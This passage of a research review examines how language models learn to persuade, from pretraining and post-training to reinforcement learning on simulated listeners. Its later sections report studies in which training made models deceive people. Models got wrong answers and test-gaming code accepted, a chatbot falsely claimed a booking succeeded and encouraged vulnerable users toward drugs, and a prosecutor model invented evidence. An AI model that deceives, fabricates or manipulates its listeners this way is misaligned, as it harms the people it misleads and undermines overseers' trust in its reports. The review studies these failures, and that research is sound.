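Silver and Sutton also suggest that a system could predict how someone will respond to each possible action and choose the one with the best predicted result. A pretrained model can already do a crude version of this by writing a reply and predicting the listener's answer. But it learned to predict those answers from observation alone, so it could expect gentle replies to work better for the same bad reason as before. Silver and Sutton would have the system correct its predictions against what actually happens, so it would still need trials.

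### Can words alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the more radical objection that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker wants to achieve with it. The training data contain the expressions but not the speakers' intentions or the world they are talking about.

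They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them, B, will answer the other, A. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It can pass as B in small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A may accept this. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

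Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn language just by listening. English-learning babies picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person who played with them but not from Mandarin television or radio.

Bender and Koller think that the octopus can pass as B in small talk because such messages mainly serve a social purpose, and that A accepts its reply about the catapult because she supplies the meaning herself. If they are right, a system might persuade people without understanding anything, since persuasion also depends on what happens in the listener's mind. So their argument doesn't predict that the models in these experiments would fail.

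Conspiracy believers often gave reasons that nobody else gave, and chatbots still produced replies that lowered their belief. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly come up with new things to say. Whether or not the chatbots understood the believers, they weren't looking up stored answers. Andreas would say they could do this because intentions leave traces in text and a good predictor learns to use them.

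Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems that have learned from nothing but text prediction, so it doesn't fully apply to chatbots that have also learned from people's ratings. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text that comes with information about its effects, such as conversations that record whether the speaker succeeded. They concede that computer code published with tests might also teach some meaning, if the developer has built the system to recognise the tests. Deltas are similar, since they show whether an argument worked and come with an explanation in plain English.

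The objection is strongest when persuasion depends on information that isn't in the text. A salesperson may notice that a customer keeps looking at the price tag and offer a cheaper product before the customer speaks. A language model that receives only the text of the conversation doesn't get that cue, however much text it was trained on.

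## What model size, chat training and persuasion data each contribute

Theory suggests that pretraining can teach a model to persuade, but measuring how well, and how much the later stages of training add, requires changing one factor at a time and testing each version on people. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments, published in Science that December.

Three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They involved 42,357 different people; the usual figure of 76,977 participants includes people once for each experiment they joined. A computer randomly chose which model each participant talked to, what extra training it had, which of eight prompts it followed, and whether it had information about the participant. The average effect across these versions was 9.4 points. The table shows what each change added.

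| Change | Compared with | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | Smaller open models with the same chat tuning | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | The same open models without it | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Reward model choosing each reply | The same open models without it | 2.3 |
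| Reward model choosing each reply | The same commercial models without it | 0.6 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | Prompt asking only for persuasiveness | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | No information | 0.4 |

### Model size

The researchers measured size by the amount of computation in pretraining:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns to predict. The smallest model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 5,000 times as many.

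We can learn little about pretraining by comparing commercial chatbots of different sizes, because each company trains its models differently after pretraining. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the open models identical chat tuning. Each tenfold increase in computation then added 1.83 points, with an uncertainty range of 1.42 to 2.25, or about 6.8 points from the smallest model to the largest.

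This is the closest test in the study of what pretraining contributes. The models had learned from the same conversations and used prompts from the same set of eight, so the differences between them must come from pretraining. None of them had received feedback on whether a listener had changed their mind, and the researchers did not pick the best prompt for them. In the second experiment, two chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 moved opinions by 7.3 points on average. The smaller one moved them by about 6, so the larger one probably moved them by 8 or 9. That is about the same as the 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the third experiment.

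Every model had at least chat tuning, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a model would be after pretraining alone. The hundred thousand conversations used for chat tuning are a tiny amount of text next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and they probably teach a model mostly to behave like an assistant. But they came from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated dialogues, and human ratings had shaped ChatGPT's style. The open models may therefore have indirectly learned some of what raters like.

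The measure of size also combines the amount of training text with the number of parameters, and doubling either counts the same. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore counts as larger than a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion. It's unclear whether more text or more parameters contributed more to persuasion.

Larger models could persuade better without understanding people any better. Larger chat-tuned models also got more of their facts right. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that larger models may persuade better because their writing is more coherent and consistent, and it found that the benefit of size fell off sharply for single messages. In the conversations, a curve that could flatten out did not predict the results any better than a straight line, perhaps because keeping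 up a coherent argument over several turns is harder than writing 200 words. Even on the straight line, though, persuasion rose by only 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computation.

### What companies add

Among the commercial models, size made no reliable difference to persuasion. A tenfold increase added 0.3 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to 1.9. xAI's Grok-3 took about 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, according to outside estimates, but it moved opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

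That version and the one from August 2024 are probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. From their curve for all models, the researchers predict that a model with 100 times the computation of the largest ones at the time would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. They conclude that companies are more likely to make models more persuasive through new post-training than by making them larger.

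Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions. When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, the newer one made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Its claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's. This is a guess, but training on human ratings could have had both effects if raters liked specific details and seldom checked them.

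This result weakens the case that text is enough, because one of the largest gains in the study came from a stage of training that companies keep secret and that usually includes reactions from people. The chat-tuned models could persuade without this stage, but the most persuasive model in the study had been through it.

### Copying successes and choosing among drafts

Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama models to copy 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

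One likely reason is that a conversation can end in a large change of opinion because the listener was easy to move. Suppose that the quality of the persuasion varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the listeners' own readiness to move varies with one of 20. Someone who ranks the conversations by how far the listener moved and keeps the top tenth will get persuasion that is better than average by only

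1.75 × 2² / √(2² + 20²) ≈ 0.35 points,

where 1.75 is the average height of the top tenth of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that copies these conversations perfectly will gain about a third of a point. The Reddit experiment's fine-tuned model, which had copied only winning comments, also did no better than untrained ones, and in fact did worse.

Choosing each reply with a reward model worked better. The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o on the 56,283 conversations GPT-4o had with participants in the first experiment. They used it to choose among 12 drafts at every turn, or 20 in the third experiment.

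With the reward model, the Llama models gained 2.3 points. The reward model was trained on both failed and successful conversations, unlike the model that only copied. The reward model's data were also better than a forum's because a computer chose the prompt at random, so easily persuaded listeners were as likely to get one strategy as another. On a forum, people choose a gentle or blunt tone to suit the poster, which can make the wrong tone look effective.

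The commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points. They gained nothing in the second experiment (−0.08) and 0.8 in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, so the reward model has less to choose from. As in the earlier example with 16 drafts, the gain depends on how well the reward model's scores match real persuasiveness, and it grows in proportion to how much the drafts vary. If the reward model scored both kinds of drafts equally well, the commercial models' drafts would have to vary about a quarter as much as the open models' to explain the difference in gains.

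Commercial models may also have had less to gain because their developers had already trained them to write the kind of reply that the reward model scores highly. If so, ordinary ratings would have taught them some of what the persuasion data could teach. The researchers also point out that the reward model only chose among drafts written under the same prompt. It might have helped more if it could have switched strategies in the middle of a conversation.

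Hackenburg and colleagues found that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Getting the same gain from size alone would take about 40 times as much computation, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase. The researchers worry that people with few resources could build strong persuaders in this way. However, a version of GPT-4o picked every reply, so the small model still depended on a much larger one.

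Collecting the data also took about 8,400 hours of listeners' time, for 56,283 conversations at nine minutes each. Using the data raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, and that of commercial models by 0.6 points, from 9.8. These modest gains are the study's most direct measure of what experience with real listeners adds. But the researchers used only one round of that experience, and the persuading models didn't learn from it themselves.

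### Prompts and personal information

The researchers tried four prompts besides the information prompt, deep canvassing, storytelling and the plain instruction to be persuasive. One told the model to show that other people agree with the position, one to appeal to the listener's moral values, and one to use the techniques of British parliamentary debates. The last let it choose from descriptions of all the strategies.

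The information prompt, which told the models to use facts, was 27 per cent more persuasive than the plain instruction. The second-best prompt beat the plain instruction by 1.4 points, while moral appeals and deep canvassing both did worse than the plain instruction. The prompt that offered all the strategies therefore came second at best, at least 0.9 points behind the information prompt. So the models didn't identify the strategy that worked best on these listeners, even when the prompt described all of them.

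The results don't show that stories or attentive listening are weak in general. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a chatbot may be bad at using them, for instance because people see it as less empathetic than a person.

Using personal information about the listener added 0.43 points, with a range of uncertainty from 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers put the listener's opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with personal details such as age, gender, education, party and trust in AI, or gave those details to the reward model. None of the three methods ever added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, that GPT-4's written messages worked about as well when the model had no information about the reader.

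Responding to a particular person still matters. People talking to a chatbot usually say what they think within a turn or two, so a model without a profile of them soon learns the most useful thing a profile would contain. Reading GPT-4o's written message moved opinions by 6.1 points in the first experiment, and talking to it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation added 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for either customised or interactive messages over a generic message, but their study was much smaller.

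### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think most of these changes worked by getting more facts into the conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

To measure how much claims mattered overall, they first predicted the number of claims in each version of the experiment from the model, its training, its prompt and whether it had personal information. Then they tested how well these predicted numbers explained people's opinions after the conversation. They compared the result with two limits. One was a calculation that ignored claims, and the other also used the best available prediction of the opinion change itself. If *R*² is the share of the variation in opinions that a calculation explains, the share due to claims is in effect

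(*R*² with claims − *R*² without) / (best *R*² − *R*² without).

Claims explained 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between versions of the experiment for all models, and 75 per cent for the commercial ones. These figures don't apply to differences between individual listeners, such as why one changed their mind and another didn't.

The number of claims explains less of the reward model's success. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. Across prompts, each extra claim went with 0.30 points of persuasion. That rate may not apply exactly to other changes, but it implies a gain of about 0.35 points, and the actual gain was 2.3. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as picking claims that suited the listener or putting them better. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly stress that persuasion and claims rose together, but skill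 could explain much of the rise in persuasion.

### More persuasive, less accurate

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings also agreed well with the fact-checkers'. It rated 81 per cent of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The table shows the percentage of accurate claims from two of the most persuasive models.

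| Model | Information prompt (%) | Other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72 | 82 |

A model that must supply 25 claims may soon run out of ones it can state accurately. The reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them more persuasive. Accuracy may have improved because GPT-4o wrote many of those conversations and was more accurate than the models trained on them.

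The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than with the ordinary information prompt, but was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Among versions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive.

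This seems to contradict the conspiracy experiments, where an instruction to use only accurate claims made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory. The difference is probably due to the subject. Plenty of true facts support each side of a question like the pension age, so a persuader has no need to invent any, whereas someone arguing that the government controls people with chemicals from aircraft soon has to make things up.

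The researchers also estimated how persuasive AI could be with the best combination of model, training, prompt and personal information. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations, without drawing on their outcomes. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall. A campaign that copied this combination would be relying on the results of trials on tens of thousands of people.

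### When fine-tuning did help

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite about fine-tuning in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. In their study, 835 Americans read a short text on each of ten political questions, such as whether to abolish the penny, and rated their agreement before and after reading it. Each text came from one of five sources, and the four AI sources tailored their texts to the reader's personal details.

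| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| One neutral sentence stating the position | 0.056 |
| Llama fine-tuned on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then fine-tuned on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then given preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments raised the effect from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). But the gain is measured against a model already trained on web pages that promote conspiracy theories. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused when they told it to make a text more persuasive, so they trained it on those pages until it complied.

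The training data also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people. Dalmiere and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset that pairs claims with written arguments, and they don't report removing the unconvincing arguments for this step. Their model may have learned to write a proper argument, which Hackenburg's chat-tuned models could already do. Fine-tuning can greatly help a model that lacks this skill without improving one that already has it.

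Preference training was meant to teach the model the difference between good and bad arguments. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim and kept only pairs in which one argument had moved its readers' ratings over 2 points further than the other. They then used identity preference optimisation, which calculates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model has become to write each argument since training began. The method pushes the gap between the better argument's value and the worse one's towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), where τ sets how far the model may drift from its starting point.

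This added 0.007, which is close to zero, though the margin of error of about 0.05 either way doesn't rule out a useful gain. The pairs came from the same collection that the model had already learned to imitate, so they contained little new information. A reader's shift is also a noisy signal, because when two people each read a different argument, the "better" one may have had the more open-minded reader. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations, enough for some of this noise to cancel out.

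It is harder to explain why GPT-4 did no better than a single neutral sentence. In other studies its messages have changed people's opinions, and written messages from the related GPT-4o moved them by 6 points. Perhaps people who rate a statement, read for 45 seconds and rate it again tend to repeat their first answer, or GPT-4 wrote cautious, balanced texts. An additional analysis in the same paper puts GPT-4 clearly ahead of the neutral sentence at low, middling and high levels of initial agreement, which can't be right if the averages are the same. The study wasn't preregistered, and it is too small and inconsistent to outweigh a finding from thousands of conversations.

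### Persuading without being asked

In nearly all these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade, so the results measure its ability to persuade people rather than its tendency to do so unasked. Training can change one without the other. Examples are Llama's refusal to write persuasively and GPT-5.2's habit of arguing against conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote.

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tries to persuade people without being told to. The researchers removed the instruction to persuade from its prompt and gave it conversations with simulated users who doubted some claim. Another model judged whether Qwen's first reply tried to win the user over to the claim. Before any extra training, Qwen's reply did so for 59 per cent of harmless opinions and 23 per cent of conspiracy theories.

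They then fine-tuned it on the same Anthropic collection of arguments, after removing all the deliberately deceptive ones. Attempts to persuade rose to 72 per cent for harmless opinions and 59 per cent for conspiracy theories, although the remaining arguments were about harmless subjects. When a user said that bottled juice was as good as fresh, the original model compared the two, but the fine-tuned one argued that fresh juice had an unrivalled taste. The fine-tuned model also argued for 4 per cent of the plainly harmful claims, which the original never did.

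Chang and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activity towards traits such as evil or flattery while it wrote, but this didn't reliably change how often it tried to persuade. Their test counted only arguments in favour of a claim, so a model that argued hard against one scored nothing. It also counted attempts to persuade whether or not they changed anyone's mind.

Their result suggests another possible explanation for Dalmiere and colleagues' findings. If copying arguments makes a model take sides more readily, the fine-tuned Llama may have moved readers further than GPT-4 because it had become more willing to argue. Nobody has tested this, but it would reconcile the two studies, since Hackenburg and colleagues' models had clear instructions to take a side and didn't need fine-tuning to make them argue.

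Ordinary chatbots use persuasive techniques in almost every reply, according to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026). The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations in which users asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for information or advice, using questions from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Another model checked the replies against a list of 40 techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63 per cent of the most popular human comments on the same posts. The models appealed to logic in 69 per cent of their replies, and people did so in 23 per cent of theirs. People relied more often than the models on fear or other negative emotions and on personal testimony.

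These numbers are less alarming than they seem. The list of persuasive techniques includes encouragement, framing and logical appeal, so a chatbot that gives a reason for its advice counts as using one. The conversations also had no real users, so the numbers don't measure whether anyone's mind changed. In Kalla's eight-week trial with real users, a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views whenever the subject came up hardly changed them.

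## Models that practised on simulated or real listeners

Almost all the persuasive models described so far learned from text, ratings or other people's conversations. A few systems have learned the way sceptics think they must, by trying something on a listener, seeing what happened and adjusting. The listener was usually another model, which raises the further question of whether the gains hold with people.

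### Cicero

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power and compete for territory, negotiating before every round of moves. Players can't succeed alone, so they have to form alliances and eventually betray their allies. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

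Cicero's planner, which chooses the moves, improved by playing against itself. Its language model, which writes messages to fit those moves, learned only by imitating records of games between people.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Cicero's messages affected its results. Seven copies of Cicero played one another in 180 games, and only three of them could send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) compared with random messages, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.9. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

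The researchers then ran 24 games with 69 people and had Cicero fill the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its record is therefore less overwhelming than 20 wins in 24 games suggests, though still clearly better than the humans'.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned moves before each negotiation. They counted a suggestion as successful if the player then made the suggested move and it hadn't been in the plan. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero's suggestions to people.

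Some of this gap may come from distrust. Players knew a program was playing, and by the end they could usually tell which powers it controlled. They suspected 14 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7 per cent of people's, although Cicero broke fewer promises. Still, the part of Cicero that had practised won the games, while the part that had only copied people was about half as persuasive as people were. This result supports sceptics of learning from text alone, but Cicero's language model dates from 2022, well before the chatbots that tied with debating champions.

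### Training one model to move another

Game moves have an exact score, and a conversation has none unless someone supplies it. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a second model as both listener and scorer. Their experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers took claims from four collections of human arguments, including r/ChangeMyView and the website debate.org, and made about 2,700 training cases.
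2. Llama 3.1 8B played the listener. It chose one of seven positions on a claim, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7).
3. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote a message in favour of the claim.
4. The listener read the message and chose a position again.
5. The persuader's reward was the value of the listener's new position minus the value of its starting one. In the units of the reported results, moving a listener from 3 to 5 is worth 2 points.
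6. Reinforcement learning on these rewards adjusted the persuader. The listener itself never changed.

The table shows how far the persuader moved different listeners in three rounds of conversation, before and after training with one of the two methods that Cheng and You tried.

| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the listener used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
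| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The persuader also improved against two listeners it hadn't practised on, so it hadn't only learned the quirks of one model. But the choice of listener mattered far more than practice. The untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.13 points more than it moved Llama, over six times the gain from training when Llama was the listener. Model size also mattered more than practice, since DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no such training, moved Llama by 1.27 points.

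Cheng and You used people to check the simulated listener, but not to test the trained persuader. Forty-five online workers read 149 conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 was the persuader and judged the listener's reactions. Overall, they found that the listener's opinions shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

### What model listeners respond to

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, found that people and models prefer different arguments. Their persuaders win trust by admitting that they might be lying. Suppose that a buyer thinks a used car is as likely to be good as bad. The seller says that the car is good, and adds that if it were bad, there would be an 80 per cent chance of hearing the same thing. The buyer's belief that the car is good should then rise from 50 per cent to

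0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 per cent.

One version of the persuader spelled out such calculations, and another made the same case in everyday language. The researchers trained small models by supervised fine-tuning on about 1,700 successful dialogues from a larger model, so these models copied successes instead of practising. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, went from persuading model listeners 51 per cent of the time to 95 per cent with the calculations. Copying successes had hardly helped the models in Hackenburg's experiments. It probably worked here because the small model had to learn a format it could not yet produce.

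The calculations were persuasive partly because of how they looked. When the researchers replaced them with sums unrelated to the decision, success among listeners who knew the method fell only from 80 to 75 per cent, which could be chance. Sums with wrong answers reduced it to 56 per cent. When 25 AI researchers compared the messages without knowing which method had produced them, they liked the everyday version best, but four language models acting as judges leaned towards the version with calculations. A model that practised on those judges would learn to use calculations, even though the human readers preferred everyday language.

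Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to make the artificial listener more lifelike. Each listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threatened identity or a dislike of pressure, and hardens against any tactic that the persuader repeats more than twice without progress. After every turn, software puts three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the listener, for example whether it is now more open to the proposal, and then discards the copy. If *B* is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the persuader earns

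(*B* now − *B* one turn earlier) / 2.

A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore earns 0.15. At the end, the persuader gets 3 points for full acceptance and loses 3 for a rejection, with smaller amounts in between. Another model's rating of the persuader's strategy adjusts the total.

After this training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of 120 new scenarios. The same model trained only on final outcomes reached 35.8 per cent. The best of five models without this training, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8 per cent, so 1,800 practice scenarios apparently lifted a small model above much stronger ones. But the trained model had thousands of chances to learn the listener's rules, which were new to the stronger models. The skill also carried over when other models played the listener, but this is weaker evidence of general skill if they followed the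 same rules.

Researchers have also trained models for everyday social goals. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a model that plays every part in a conversation and learns from about 3,200 samples. GPT-5-Chat scores the results on seven criteria, including whether a character reached its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship. *SocialRL* (2026) also uses model judges to score goals and relationships. These scores penalise a persuader who wins an argument but damages the relationship, though a model still judges whether the damage occurred.

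*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a rare check with people, in which five doctoral students compared transcripts. They preferred the trained model's acting to that of the untrained model 70 per cent of the time, and to that of models trained by other kinds of reinforcement learning 55 to 60 per cent of the time. The students judged how well the model stayed in character, and it wasn't trying to influence them.

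### Training on approval

Models can also be rewarded, directly or indirectly, for winning people's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects truthfulness. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human ratings.) They trained small models to answer questions about a long text, with an argument for each answer, and to write short programs. For the questions, they used reward models built from human judgements. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

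They then tested the models on 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how their approval changed and how often they accepted a wrong answer or program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong work accepted before (%) | Wrong work accepted after (%) |
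|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, from general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, from two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models became better at making their work look correct, but it was hardly more often correct than before. The question-answering models invented more convincing statistics and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which incorrect programs now often passed.

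Training made the models more convincing to the people who later judged their work, even though those people took no part in it. This is the best evidence that practice on a stand-in can carry over to people, and the skill that carried over was getting wrong answers accepted. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness were right more often, and their wrong answers misled people much less. So the choice of reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

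Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what would happen if developers trained chatbots on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. They trained Llama 3 8B and simulated the users, mostly with the same model. After each round of conversations, they updated the chatbot on the feedback, then ran another round.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to dislike hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users said they wanted to return to drugs or violence and approved of answers that encouraged them, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

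When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Recognising who will respond to what is a central part of social skill, and the chatbot learned to do it through trial and error. But the vulnerable users were easy to recognise because they came with background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which real people don't provide.

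Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left a subtler kind of manipulation. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent most people, but argue that a small minority who give this kind of feedback would be enough to produce the behaviour.

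### A prosecutor that learned to invent evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded small Qwen models for changing a listener's belief instead of winning approval. The models played the prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor can identify anything the prosecutor makes up. After three rounds, the reward was the juror's final belief in guilt minus its initial belief, plus a little for correct formatting.

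The juror in the harder version began 10 per cent sure of guilt. Before training, the smaller prosecutor, Qwen3-4B, raised this by 49 points on average in the test trials. After training on 1,121 trials, it raised it by 86 points, to 96 per cent, which is higher than real prosecutors get from sceptical jurors. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also began using phrases like "I urge you to update your belief", which make sense only to a listener that has been asked to report a belief.

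To find out why, Wei and colleagues compared the juror's final belief with the tactics used in 8,800 conversations, controlling for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly linked to larger shifts in belief, but logical argument was also linked to larger shifts. The reward didn't distinguish between these tactics, so training favoured whichever the model found first.

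The models showed the same habit in role-plays they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Teaching them to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

Penalties worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic in a conversation, so using three kinds cancelled out the largest possible gain in belief. The smaller prosecutor then used 57 per cent fewer kinds of forbidden tactic, but its effect on the juror grew by only 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent without penalties. Roughly two-thirds of the gain from practice may therefore have come from penalised tactics, although penalties can also discourage a model from trying honest approaches. Training the prosecutor first on clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini,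 worked somewhat better, with 72 per cent fewer kinds of forbidden tactic and a 31 per cent larger effect.

Qwen3.5-35B was both juror and auditor. It accepted the prosecutor's account as a juror, but it could pick out the prosecutor's inventions when instructed to look for them.

### A new skill or a weakness in the judge

These experiments may show that practice teaches a skill that text can't, such as noticing which approach a particular listener responds to. Or practice may mostly teach a model which tricks work on its judge.

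The evidence that these models learned a skill is that their gains held when the listener changed. Practising on varied listeners seems to help with this. In Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, persuaders that practised on a mixture of listeners moved beliefs further in new cases than those that practised only on listeners who weigh evidence by the laws of probability. Examples suggest that the persuaders trained on the mixture learned to anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence more carefully, which ought to work on people too. The researchers also fitted their artificial judges to real Old Bailey verdicts by estimating how much weight each court gave to new evidence and to its starting belief, which is a promising way to make simulated listeners behave more like people.

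The evidence that models learn to exploit simulated listeners comes from the juror that believed almost anything and the judges that preferred sums. Language models are trained on much the same text, so a trick that works on one may work on several, and transfer from Llama to Mistral is weak evidence of transfer to people. The studies of simulated customers and Reddit posters also found that models were poor substitutes for people.

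The two readings overlap because a judge may have the same weaknesses as people. Wen and colleagues' models learned to exploit a reward that favoured fluent argument, and the same tactics worked on people who favoured it too. Training on people's reactions is more likely to teach tactics that affect people, whereas training on a simulated listener may teach some that affect only models.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on its own conversations with people whose beliefs were measured, then compared it with the untrained version on new people. The closest is a reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built from stored conversations with people and tested on other people, with modest gains. Cost is a weak reason for this gap. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained their model on 14,400 conversations (1,800 scenarios, four attempts at each, two passes). Using real listeners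 would have cost about £40,000, at 14 minutes per conversation and £12 an hour.

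## Actions, negotiation and long relationships

A union official who is good at winning over strangers may still be poor at settling a pay dispute. The employer also wants something and changes tactics when the official does, and both sides know things they won't reveal. They will meet again next year, so a trick that works now may hurt the official later, and it may take months to find out whether the deal was a good one. Persuasion experiments usually leave all of this out. A paid participant with nothing at stake reads arguments for ten minutes and rates their opinion on a slider. Models that practised on simulated listeners mostly trained for a similar task, and success at it may or may not carry over to other social tasks.

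### From opinions to actions

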